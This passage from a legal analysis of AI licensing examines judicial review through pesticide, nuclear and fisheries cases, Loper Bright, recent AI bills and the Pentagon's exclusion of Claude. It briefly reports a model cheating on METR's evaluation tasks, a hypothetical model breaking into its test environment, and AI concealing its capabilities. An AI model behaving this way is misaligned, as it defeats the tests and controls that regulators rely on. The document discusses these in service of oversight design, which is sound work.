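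The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), without deciding whether the Commission had the power to license the site. The statute lets only a "party aggrieved" ask a court to review such an order. The majority held that in a licensing case this means the applicant or someone who has successfully intervened, as the unions had in the Detroit case, and that sending comments is not enough. It also refused to let the challengers avoid this limit by claiming that the Commission had acted wholly outside its powers. Someone denied leave to intervene may challenge the denial in court, but Fasken had already done so and lost. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that both challengers had participated enough to count as parties.

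Congress's choice between "party aggrieved" and the tobacco statute's "any person adversely affected" would therefore affect who can sue over an AI licence. A developer refused a licence could sue under either phrase. Under "party aggrieved", a retailer could not help the developer choose a court unless the retailer had joined the agency's proceeding. A safety group opposing an approval would also have to join in time, which would be difficult if the agency kept applications confidential until it decided them.

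### A licence to train and a licence to deploy

Salvador's scheme already includes an authorisation before training, and Congress could borrow the wording of the reactor regulation for it. Before training, the agency would decide whether it had enough information to expect that the developer could build and release a model of the general type proposed without undue risk. Before deployment, it would examine the finished model and make a firm finding. The agency would not need test results from a model that did not yet exist to make the first decision, and it could use any better tests developed since then to make the second.

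Congress should write both standards into the statute. In 1961 the Supreme Court accepted the two-stage procedure partly out of respect for the Commission's reading of the law, but a court today would interpret the statute independently.

Unlike a reactor under construction, which has no fuel in it and can't melt down, a partly trained model may already be dangerous, because the developer's staff can use it and a thief can copy it. The agency would therefore need firm findings on security and internal use before training began, and it could postpone only its findings about release.

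Justice Douglas's worry about momentum would also apply. A developer that has paid for a large training run will press hard for permission to sell the model, and officials who approved the training may not want to admit they were wrong. Congress could give the second decision to different staff. The agency could also state in the training licence how it will test the finished model, including how it will score cheating. Stating the scoring rule in the licence would have removed the main defect in the example denial, because the developer would have known the rule before it spent the money.

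Such a commitment would make it harder for the agency to change its tests later. A developer that had trained a model under a written scoring rule would have a much stronger claim that it relied on the rule than the e-cigarette makers had about the FDA's vague guidance. The agency could reserve the right to tighten its tests, and warn developers that they train at their own risk, as the Atomic Energy Commission warned the company near Detroit. But reserving more freedom would make the commitment less useful to developers deciding whether to train.

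The agency could also expand a model's use in stages, much as Fermi 1's power was raised gradually. It could license the model for a small group of customers first, then for more, reviewing the results before each expansion. That would produce evidence about real use, which no test before release can provide. The agency would have to be able to reverse a step, as the operators did when they shut the reactor down, so this would not work for a model that anyone can download.

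## Sulfoxaflor and nanosilver: approvals and conditions based on incomplete data

People also sue agencies they consider too lenient. Between 2013 and 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against EPA in three such cases, each over a pesticide that EPA had approved on incomplete evidence.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) bans the sale of any pesticide that EPA has not registered. The agency may not register one that would cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". These effects include unreasonable risks to people. EPA weighs the risks against the product's benefits, and courts ask whether substantial evidence supports its decision.

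### Selling first and testing later

Full registration requires enough data to judge a pesticide's risks. For a pesticide with a new active ingredient, Congress also created a temporary licence called conditional registration. EPA lists four requirements:

1. The data are missing because the company has not had enough time to produce them since EPA asked for them.
2. The company delivers them by a deadline, and they do not reveal a risk above set limits.
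3. Use of the pesticide in the meantime will not cause any unreasonable risk.
4. Its use is in the public interest.

A company may therefore submit some evidence about long-term use later, but EPA must already know enough to make the third and fourth findings. Senator Leahy, who sponsored the provision, told the Senate in 1977 that it was for "the truly exceptional case", such as a serious pest problem that existing products could not solve.

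### The missing bee studies

In 2010 Dow AgroSciences applied to register sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that plants absorb into their pollen and nectar. EPA first estimated that a bee would probably swallow 4.3 micrograms, about 83 times the 0.052 micrograms that killed half the bees in laboratory tests. EPA requires further study whenever the ratio of these two doses exceeds 0.4, the level at which it expects 10% or more of the bees to die. With measured residues, the ratio fell to 5.7 or less, but it stayed above 0.4 for every type of bee that EPA assessed.

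In the next stage, researchers enclose whole colonies in tunnels with treated crops. Dow submitted six such studies. Five used less than the 0.133 pounds per acre that Dow wanted approved, and the sixth used that rate in only two of its seven applications. In the two most useful studies of young bees, 56% and 65% of the young in the untreated tunnels died, so nobody could tell how much the insecticide had added to the deaths.

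In January 2013 EPA proposed a conditional registration at a lower rate, 0.09 pounds per acre, and asked Dow for two more studies. That May it registered sulfoxaflor unconditionally at the same rate, although Dow had not completed the studies. EPA said the lower rate, longer gaps between sprayings and limits on spraying around flowering would protect bees enough, but it had no data on how well these measures worked. The flowering limits could not apply to crops like citrus that flower continuously, so the citrus label only suggested precautions, such as warning beekeepers within a mile.

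Beekeepers challenged the approval of sulfoxaflor and won in the Ninth Circuit in *Pollinator Stewardship Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). The court found that the data gaps EPA had identified in January remained at the lower application rate of roughly 0.09 pounds per acre. Only parts of two studies had tested that rate, and parasitic mites had infested the hives in one of them.

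EPA and Dow argued that because the studies were inconclusive, they showed that sulfoxaflor did not cause unreasonable harm. The court answered that "[n]either logic nor precedent can sustain this position." EPA also argued that it did not need the tunnel studies because, at the lower rate, only 2 of 66 nectar samples and 1 of 66 pollen samples in one study exceeded its level of concern. The court replied that EPA's own regulations required field tests once the data indicated a risk, and that the court could not change a threshold the agency had chosen.

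Judge Smith agreed with the result but wrote separately. He usually defers to agencies on science, but EPA had repeatedly filled gaps in the data by citing its beliefs and its "best professional judgement". If that were enough, he wrote, an agency could always win with a sworn statement that an expert's experience made his opinion trustworthy. He suspected that EPA had approved the product in response to public pressure and then justified the decision with studies it had already found inadequate.

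Dow's researchers tested lower doses than customers would use, and an AI agency could make the same mistake by testing a model with too little computing time. If it gives the model one hour per task and customers can buy ten, the results are weak evidence about the product on sale. The agency could license only the one-hour version, but it would still need enough evidence about that version.

The court could have left the registration in force while EPA corrected its mistake. To decide, judges weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption that vacatur would cause. The court vacated the registration because bee populations were already precarious and because EPA might decide differently once it had proper studies. The Ninth Circuit (2022) ruled on another challenge to sulfoxaflor seven years later.

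### A safety margin of exactly 1,000

Nanosilver consists of tiny silver particles that can stop the growth of bacteria that make fabrics smell. In December 2011, EPA gave a company called HeiQ a four-year conditional registration to sell a nanosilver powder, AGS-20, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that sued. EPA considered the risk to a three-year-old who wears and chews treated clothing.

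EPA calculated a "margin of exposure", which is a dose that appears harmless divided by the dose the child would receive. For the first dose, it used 0.5 milligrams of nanosilver per kilogram of body weight per day, which mice had swallowed for 28 days without ill effects. It then set a target margin of 1,000 by multiplying three safety factors of ten, which allowed for differences between mice and people, differences among people, and the incomplete data on nanosilver. EPA wrote that a margin above 1,000 was not a concern, but that a margin of 1,000 or less was and required mitigation.

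The calculation for the highest dose, from fabric with a surface coating, went as follows.

| Step | Result (mg per kg per day, except the margin) |
|---|---|
| Dose from chewing | 0.00047 |
| Dose through the skin | 0.000027 |
| Total, rounded to two significant digits | 0.00050 |
| Margin: 0.5 ÷ 0.00050 | 1,000 |

EPA nevertheless wrote that all its margins exceeded 1,000. NRDC did not raise the error in its opening brief, so the judges raised it themselves and asked for further arguments. EPA's lawyers replied that the unrounded total was 0.000497, which gives a margin of 1,006.

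In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the Ninth Circuit rejected this because EPA had rounded the two doses before adding them. A dose reported as 0.00047 could be anything from 0.000465 to 0.000475. With both doses rounded, the true margin could be anywhere between about 995 and 1,017, so the published figures could not show whether it was above or below the threshold.

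EPA also argued that its assumptions were so cautious that a margin near 1,000 was safe. The judges accepted this as a practical point but considered it legally irrelevant. "This is EPA's rule, not ours," they wrote. The agency could revise its threshold in future but could not ignore it in this decision.

The court was much more lenient about the assumptions behind the calculation. NRDC wanted EPA to use the weight of an infant, who would receive a larger dose per kilogram. The majority thought it reasonable to use a toddler's weight because toddlers can chew harder. Judge Adelman dissented because EPA had never given that reason, and under *Chenery* he seems to have the better argument. But the majority's approach gives an agency considerable freedom to choose its assumptions and very little room to excuse a result that fails its own test.

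The FDA had avoided this problem in the e-cigarette case because its guidance was too vague to commit it to anything. The EPA had committed itself with one sentence in the decision document, even though that sentence was not a formal regulation.

The example agency's 24-hour limit could therefore also cause trouble when the agency grants a licence. Suppose it licensed a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which passes under METR's standard scoring. An opponent could argue that the agency should have used the top of METR's range or scored the cheating runs differently. The agency would have a good answer if it had said in advance that the limit applied to the central estimate, with cheating runs counted as failures. But it could not license a model with a central estimate of 25 hours on the ground that this was close enough to the limit.

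Describing the limit as only a trigger for closer study would not excuse the agency either. EPA's level of concern for bees was also only a trigger, and the court still required the studies.

### Who would buy the new silver?

In May 2015 EPA gave a four-year conditional registration to another nanosilver product, NSPW, which preserves plastics and textiles. To meet the public-interest requirement, EPA relied on NSPW's "potential" to cut how much silver ends up in the environment. Manufacturers need much less silver with NSPW than with conventional silver preservatives, and treated products are less likely to release silver.

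In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted both of those facts and deferred to EPA on toxicity. The agency had calculated that nanosilver in plastics would raise concern only if it were 5 to 53 times as toxic as conventional silver, and had concluded that it was not that toxic.

But the total amount of silver also depends on who buys the product. Suppose one company makes a chair with ten units of conventional silver and another makes a chair with none. If the first company switches to a nanosilver preservative that needs one unit, the two chairs together will contain one unit instead of ten. If the first company changes nothing and the second adds nanosilver, they will contain eleven. EPA cited no evidence for its assumptions that existing users of conventional silver would switch and that few other companies would start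 using nanosilver.

EPA's lawyers cited a 1983 description of the pesticide market. The judges rejected this as a late justification and doubted that it applied to silver preservatives more than 30 years later. They suggested that EPA could have looked at how manufacturers had used AGS-20, which was already registered. EPA needed some evidence, though not certainty, before it granted the registration, because the statute lets a company postpone only data about risk. The court vacated the registration in full.

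An AI agency might make a similar assumption and license a model with unusually good safeguards because it expects customers to give up less safe models. If existing customers keep using their current models and new ones adopt the licensed model, total risk could rise. The agency could ask the developer for sales data from earlier releases, which would show how many customers had switched.

### Monitoring, restricted access and later tests

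The pesticide opinions do not set out a single test for licence conditions, but together they suggest that a court would want a condition to address the risk the agency found, and evidence that the condition works. If the agency is waiting for data, the court would also expect a deadline. The deadline requirement came from FIFRA, but a court could also ask for evidence and a link between the condition and the risk under *State Farm*.

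Suppose the example agency decides to license the model instead of refusing it. The staff are worried because the model broke into parts of its test environment, but they think license conditions can make the risk acceptable.

The agency might require the developer to monitor users for signs of hacking. This would address misuse by customers, but it would do less about a model that attacks a system without being asked, unless the developer also monitored the model's own actions. The agency would need to know how often the monitoring catches attacks by this model, since results from an earlier model might not apply. It should also check for uses the monitoring can't cover, such as copies running on customers' own computers. Telling those customers to be careful would resemble the advice on the citrus label.

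The agency could instead restrict access to vetted companies. Fewer potential criminals would then have access, but again this would not stop the model from misbehaving by itself. The agency would also be assuming that approved companies do not share or lose their accounts, which it could test with the developer's records of stolen and resold accounts.

An AI approval that requires later testing most closely resembles a pesticide's conditional registration. The agency would have to explain why the model is safe enough to use in the meantime, and a promise of future results would not suffice. If Congress copied FIFRA's wording, a developer could not get this kind of approval merely because it had skipped a test that it had time to run.

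An AI agency would find it harder to set the deadline than EPA did for pesticides. EPA could ask Dow to follow an international protocol for bee studies, whereas an AI agency might have to ask for a test that nobody has validated. It could still set a date for something achievable, such as having a second laboratory repeat the evaluation, or an inspection of the internal systems that METR says an evaluator needs to see. The licence should also be short, because a four-year term like the ones for nanosilver could outlast demand for the model.

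A deadline only helps if somebody checks whether it was met. GAO's *Pesticides*, a 2013 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the total number of conditional registrations was unclear because EPA's database did not let officials change a registration to unconditional once a company had met every requirement, and because staff had labelled some registrations conditional by mistake. NRDC's *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* highlighted two pesticides from the audit, foramsulfuron and acetamiprid, as examples of poor follow-through. EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014) explains that the auditors recommended a uniform way for staff to record when companies submitted data and when EPA reviewed them. An AI agency could avoid some of this tracking by making each licence expire automatically unless the results arrive and staff approve them.

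### Outsiders and the risk of being sued by both sides

To challenge EPA's approval of AGS-20, NRDC had to show that it threatened NRDC's members. EPA called the threat conjectural. The Ninth Circuit held that a "credible threat" was enough, because parents could not keep treated fabric out of every school bus and daycare centre. The court distinguished a case about a mercury preservative in vaccines, where the plaintiffs could choose vaccines without it.

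A safety group could make a similar argument about a model that criminals might use for hacking, because people can't avoid an attack by declining to buy the model. But the group must also trace the threatened injury back to the licence, which is harder when a criminal has to misuse the model first. A software company would have a stronger claim if the model had broken into its product during testing. Congress could still bar both from suing if it copied the nuclear statute, which allows only parties to the licensing proceeding to bring challenges.

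If outsiders can sue, an agency with an unvalidated test may face a lawsuit whatever it decides. The outcome may depend on what the statute requires when the agency lacks information. In the AGS-20 case, EPA had no data on whether other nanosilver products were chemically similar, so it left them out of its assessment. The majority allowed this. Judge Adelman noted that FIFRA permits conditional registration "only if" EPA finds that the pesticide will not cause unreasonable harm. He reasoned that an agency without the information to make that finding must refuse registration. He wrote that the majority's approach would make sense if the statute required EPA to approve a pesticide "unless" it found harm.

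The sulfoxaflor decision is closer to Judge Adelman's view, although that case was easier because EPA had called the missing studies necessary. In an AI statute, METR's conflicting estimates would likewise count against the developer if the wording were "only if" and against the agency if it were "unless".

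## Loper Bright: who decides what an AI licensing statute means

An agency that licensed AI models would constantly have to interpret its statute. If Congress required a licence before "deployment", the agency would have to decide whether the word covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. Before 2024, the agency could often have won a lawsuit over such a question even if the judges preferred the developer's reading. Since the Supreme Court decided Loper Bright, a case about herring boats, the agency can no longer count on that.

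### The fee for on-board observers

Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing the fishery. Congress made three groups pay for their observers, including foreign vessels and boats in the North Pacific, and capped the fee for two of them at 2 or 3% of the value of the catch. It did not say whether Atlantic herring boats had to pay. In 2020 the Service adopted a rule that made those boats hire their own observers on some trips. The Service estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and could reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20%.

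Several family businesses sued, arguing that Congress had never authorised the fee. The D.C. Circuit thought the statute left "some question" about this, so it applied Chevron deference, which came from a 1984 case on air pollution. Under Chevron, if Congress had not clearly answered a question, the court had to accept any permissible answer from the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. The D.C. Circuit found the Service's answer reasonable and upheld the fee. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, also upheld it in a companion case.

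In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to overrule *Chevron*, whose fate was the only question the Court had agreed to decide. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's facts and policies but none for its reading of the law, so he inferred that Congress wanted judges to answer legal questions themselves. In his view, even an unclear statute has a best reading, and ambiguity does not show that Congress meant the agency to choose, because many ambiguities are accidental.

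The government argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. The Chief Justice answered that an agency can offer its knowledge to the court without deciding what the statute means. Justice Kagan, writing for the dissenters, pointed out that section 706 does not expressly tell courts to decide legal questions afresh. The majority replied that this went without saying. At oral argument, Justice Kagan had used a future AI statute as an example, suggesting that Congress can't foresee how AI will develop and would rather have an agency than a court fill gaps in the statute.

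The justices did not decide whether the herring boats had to pay. They sent both cases back to the lower courts.

### How much an agency's reading still counts

Judges may still consult an agency's reading of its statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 case that *Loper Bright* reaffirmed, the weight they give it depends on how thorough the agency was, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. A reading is especially useful to a court if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept it ever since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

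A new AI agency would therefore benefit from publishing its interpretation of the statute's main terms in its first months and explaining the technical facts behind it. The interpretation needs to be specific because a vague one gives a judge no reason to adopt it, even though vague guidance about evidence helped the FDA in the e-cigarette case.

The Court wrote that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress enacted it. Under Chevron, an agency could replace one permissible reading with another when the technology or the President changed. An AI agency can no longer redefine "deploy" to reach a business practice that nobody foresaw, although the original meaning may cover it. This gives developers some stability because a new administration can't easily reverse a reading that a court has called the best one.

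### What the ruling left alone

The Supreme Court kept the deferential tests for facts and policy, so the deference in the nuclear waste and e-cigarette cases still holds where it concerned what the evidence showed or how cautious to be.

Courts must also respect a delegation, meaning a choice that Congress actually gave to the agency. Congress can delegate by telling the agency to define a term. A nuclear safety law, for instance, requires companies to report any "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Congress can also tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a word that leaves room for judgment. The Court's examples of such words were "appropriate" and "reasonable", and the tobacco statute uses the first in its test, "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

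The court decides whether Congress delegated authority to the agency and how far that delegation extends. If Congress did delegate authority, the court must still check, under *State Farm*, that the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

Some questions mix law and fact. In the 1940s the Supreme Court deferred to a labour board's finding that newsboys were "employees", and to another agency's finding that a railroad was not a "producer" of the coal it burned from mines it had arrangements with. Chief Justice Roberts described these decisions as closely tied to the facts and noted that the Court had not deferred consistently even then. He did not say clearly how courts should treat mixed questions now. This gap is important for AI licensing because whether a particular model poses an "unreasonable risk" is a mixed question.

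### Sorting the questions in an AI statute

Suppose the licensing statute uses the terms below without defining them or telling the agency to do so.

| Question | Kind of question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does "frontier model" include a model made by modifying an older one? | Legal | The court |
| Does "unreasonable risk" cover loss of human control? | Legal | The court |
| Is a developer's internal use "deployment"? | Legal | The court |
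| How much risk is "unreasonable"? | Delegated | The agency, within limits and with reasons |
| Did the model score above 24 hours? | Factual | The agency, if the record supports it |
| Does that score make the risk unreasonable? | Mixed | Probably the agency, if it explains the link |

Congress could move any of the first three questions to the agency by adding "as the agency shall define by rule". It could also answer them itself, as two bills have tried to do. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, uses the same figure for its "frontier models" and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. The Senate bill does not mention fine-tuning, so a court would have to decide whether "trained"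 includes it. The number of operations a developer used would remain a question of fact.

Even a numerical threshold can need interpretation. The introduced text of the House bill gives its threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. Any judge would presumably read it as 10^26, but after *Loper Bright* the agency would have no special authority to correct the error.

Both bills also deal with loss of control. One of the Senate bill's seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario" is a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". This seems to cover GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks, and perhaps many ordinary software faults. But the last item on the list is a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that is "harmful to humanity", and a developer could argue that "otherwise" limits the whole list to behaviour that is harmful to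 humanity. Under Chevron the agency could have chosen either reading, but now a court would choose.

The FRONTIER Act is clearer. A model that evades control counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if one incident could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Both bills define "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a model, but they treat internal use differently. The Senate bill bars a developer that refuses to cooperate from deploying a model, but not from using it internally, though the developer could still be fined. The House bill extends its safety assessments and emergency orders to internal use by naming it separately. If Congress wrote only "deploy" and didn't define it, a developer could cite these bills to argue that the word ordinarily means release to others. A word that looks harmless when Congress passes a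 law can later decide a case, as "manipulate" did in the 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

*Loper Bright* would hardly affect the example denial as it stands, because the developer's best objections fall under *State Farm*. It would matter if the agency defended the denial by arguing that a model that breaks into its own test is already out of control, because a court would first have to decide whether "unreasonable risk" includes that danger.

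### What lower courts did next

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined the first six months of rulings after the decision. Courts cited it more than 400 times in that period and more than 500 times by February 2025. Her data included 111 federal appeals decisions and 121 district court decisions that discussed the case seriously, plus 10 Supreme Court and 28 state court decisions. She left out about 150 district court cases that mostly mentioned it in passing.

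The lower federal courts struck down almost 84% of the new agency rules they reviewed, but upheld other agency actions more than 60% of the time. A licence refusal is one of those other actions because it is an order under the APA, but a regulation that set a capability limit for every model would be a new rule. An agency might therefore prefer to develop its standards case by case, although the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *NicQuid* shows the danger of doing so.

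These percentages are weak evidence of how much *Loper Bright* itself changed. Craig thinks courts would have struck down many of the same rules anyway, though the decision made it easier. Challengers also choose which rules to fight and often which court to use, so the rules in her sample were probably weaker than average or unusually controversial. Six months is also a short period, and she found that lower courts already disagreed about how much respect to give an agency's reading under *Skidmore*.

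### Keeping the two kinds of review apart

Eric Bolinder, a law professor who worked on the fishing companies' brief in *Loper Bright*, worries in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026) that courts will bring Chevron back by accident. He argues that judges may slide from asking what a statute means to asking whether the agency acted reasonably, and so defer on a question they should answer themselves. He discusses as an example the Rhode Island district court's opinion in the companion herring case after the Supreme Court sent it back.

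He proposes that courts first decide, without deference, whether the agency has any power to act, how far that power extends and whether the Constitution allowed Congress to grant it. They would then decide whether the agency's decision was arbitrary. Here they would be very deferential, overturning the decision only if the agency acted on a "whim" or failed to give a reasonable explanation.

This proposal could benefit an AI agency. For example, a court that had settled that the statute covers hacking risks would give the agency wide freedom to choose a scoring rule and a limit, though the agency would still have to explain both. The proposal would require more judicial restraint than the Supreme Court showed in *Ohio v. EPA*.

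It is harder to decide which questions belong to which stage. A developer will describe as many disputes as it can as legal, and the agency will call them factual. For example, whether a long time horizon can ever be a "risk" depends on what models with long time horizons do in practice, even though it sounds like a question about the meaning of the word.

Other commentators think *Loper Bright* changed much less. They argue, as Bolinder reports, that the Court only replaced *Chevron* deference with "discretion" that works in nearly the same way, since judges can still defer by finding a delegation instead of an ambiguity. The Supreme Court had not relied on *Chevron* since 2016, so the old rule had already lost much of its force there. Bolinder rejects this view because a court must now find a real grant of discretion in the statute, whereas silence or ambiguity used to be enough.

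Both sides may be right about different AI statutes. If Congress filled a statute with phrases such as "as the agency determines", the agency would keep most of the freedom it had under Chevron. If Congress left "deploy" undefined, the agency could lose a case it would have won under Chevron.

### Licensing AI under an old statute

An agency unwilling to wait for Congress might look for a licensing power in an existing law. The main obstacle is the major-questions doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. EPA had required a shift from coal towards gas and renewable energy, relying on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Six justices held that those words were not clear enough to support such a large change.

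*Loper Bright* removes the agency's advantage when a statute is unclear. The major-questions doctrine gives the advantage to the challenger, so even a plausible agency reading can fail. Justice Barrett has defended the doctrine as common sense. She wrote in 2023 that if a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun, the babysitter should not take them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days. Justice Kagan objects that the Court invented the doctrine to avoid the plain meaning of statutes. The doctrine is also hard to predict because nobody has defined how significant a question must be to trigger it.

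Tobacco regulation shows what can happen when an agency tries this. In 1996 the FDA claimed that its power over drugs and medical devices covered cigarettes. The Supreme Court rejected the claim five to four in 2000, and the decision later became one of the doctrine's foundations. The FDA gained power over tobacco only when Congress passed the 2009 Act.

The Court returned to the major-questions doctrine in February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The President had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets him "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The government could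 repeat that argument if it restricted an AI model on national security grounds.

The vote suggests that an attempt to license AI under an old statute could fail in court. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the President give government orders priority and collect information from industry. A demand for information about models is much closer to those powers than a ban on selling a model without permission is. The three justices who don't favour the doctrine might also reject such a ban, simply because the statute does not mention licences. Mark and Scher's conclusion that Congress would have to pass a new law therefore does not depend on the doctrine alone.

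A new statute that plainly required licences for frontier models would answer most of this objection. The doctrine could apply again if the agency later used the statute to control something much larger, such as all sales of computer chips.

### What three bills would leave to agencies and courts

None of the three bills compared here would license AI models. The third is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that would amend the Homeland Security Act and require certain companies to be able to shut down their systems.

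| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Main power over a model | Test it; developers that do not take part may not deploy | Suspend or restrict it in an emergency | Order it slowed or shut down |
| Review in court | No special clause | One court in Washington; provisional orders almost exempt | After a request for reconsideration |

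The Risk Evaluation Act would delegate the least authority. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The Secretary would test models but could not keep one off the market because of a bad result. A developer could deploy a model once it had joined the programme and handed over the information the Secretary requested, which might include the model itself. Since the bill has no clause on judicial review, the APA would govern any lawsuit. The parties would most likely dispute whether the requested information was "necessary to carry out the program". The bill would also require the Secretary to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days, including licensing requirements based on the test data. Congress could therefore see how the tests performed before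 making a bad result grounds for refusing a licence.

The FRONTIER Act would delegate much more. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the agency could not extend the law to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. The Under Secretary would also write the criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification". Because Congress would have expressly assigned that choice, a court would review the criteria for reasonableness instead of adopting its own best reading of the term.

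The bill would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, rather than license models. To get a licence, an organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of its plan "adequate" to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The problem of unvalidated tests would therefore arise earlier, when the Under Secretary decides which organisations to license. A refused applicant could sue under the APA and ask what made its methods worse than a licensed competitor's.

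The bill's emergency powers most closely resemble the example denial. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment using them must accompany the finding. Otherwise, the bill requires no assessment, which gives an official who fears litigation a reason not to publish methods.

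The Secretary could also issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before making the full finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but no court could review it during that time except on certain constitutional claims. A developer might argue that this delay in court review makes the order an unconstitutional prior restraint.

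A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Developers could challenge it only in the federal district court in Washington, so they could not seek a friendlier court in Texas, as the e-cigarette makers did. That restriction covers emergency orders but not the licences for assessors. The judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion "or otherwise not in accordance with law". The last phrase also appears in section 706, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *Loper Bright*. The clause would therefore not restore *Chevron*, and the court would decide for itself what "imminent" means.

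Congress could try to restore deference by expressly telling courts to accept the agency's reading. The holding in *Loper Bright* rests on the APA, which Congress can amend, but the opinion also describes interpretation as the constitutional task of judges, so such a clause would face a constitutional challenge.

The FRONTIER Act would settle some questions about old statutes. Officials, including the President, could restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency powers. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to those powers. An agency that stretched an older statute for this purpose would lose even without the major-questions doctrine.

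The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. FindLaw lists several triggers, including 10 or more deaths, more than $100 million in damage, and a determination that a system is trying to conceal its true capabilities. Officials can count deaths and estimate damage after an accident, but concealment is much harder to establish, and METR doubts that ordinary testing before release can detect it.

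A summary by PolicyRisk describes a faster procedure than the FRONTIER Act's. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary would have to answer within five days, and the company could then go to court. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, so few companies would ignore one while waiting for a judge.

### State agencies

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal APA, so it does not govern how state courts review state agencies. If a state required licences for AI models, its own law would determine how much its judges deferred to the regulator. Craig found that state courts differed widely in their reactions to the decision. The Hawaii Supreme Court strongly condemned it, while courts in states that had never deferred to agencies on the law, or had already stopped, tended to approve of it. Two states could pass identical AI statutes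 and get different answers on whether internal use counts as deployment, because only one state's courts defer to the regulator.

The FRONTIER Act would leave less room for such differences. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The audit clause also covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "approval" before releasing a model, so it appears to rule out state licensing of the kind in the example denial. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, and state rules on deference would still apply to their agencies' interpretations of those laws.

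## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude: two courts review one AI risk finding

In March 2026 the Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a risk to the department's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. A federal trial judge in California struck one down in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

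Both designations limited what the military and its contractors could buy or use. Neither refused a licence to sell, and Anthropic could still offer Claude to the public. But the government, as a licensing agency would, had to defend a finding of AI risk to judges who could not test the model themselves.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background, most of which neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

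That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

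On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. His formal determinations followed on 3 March.

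| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
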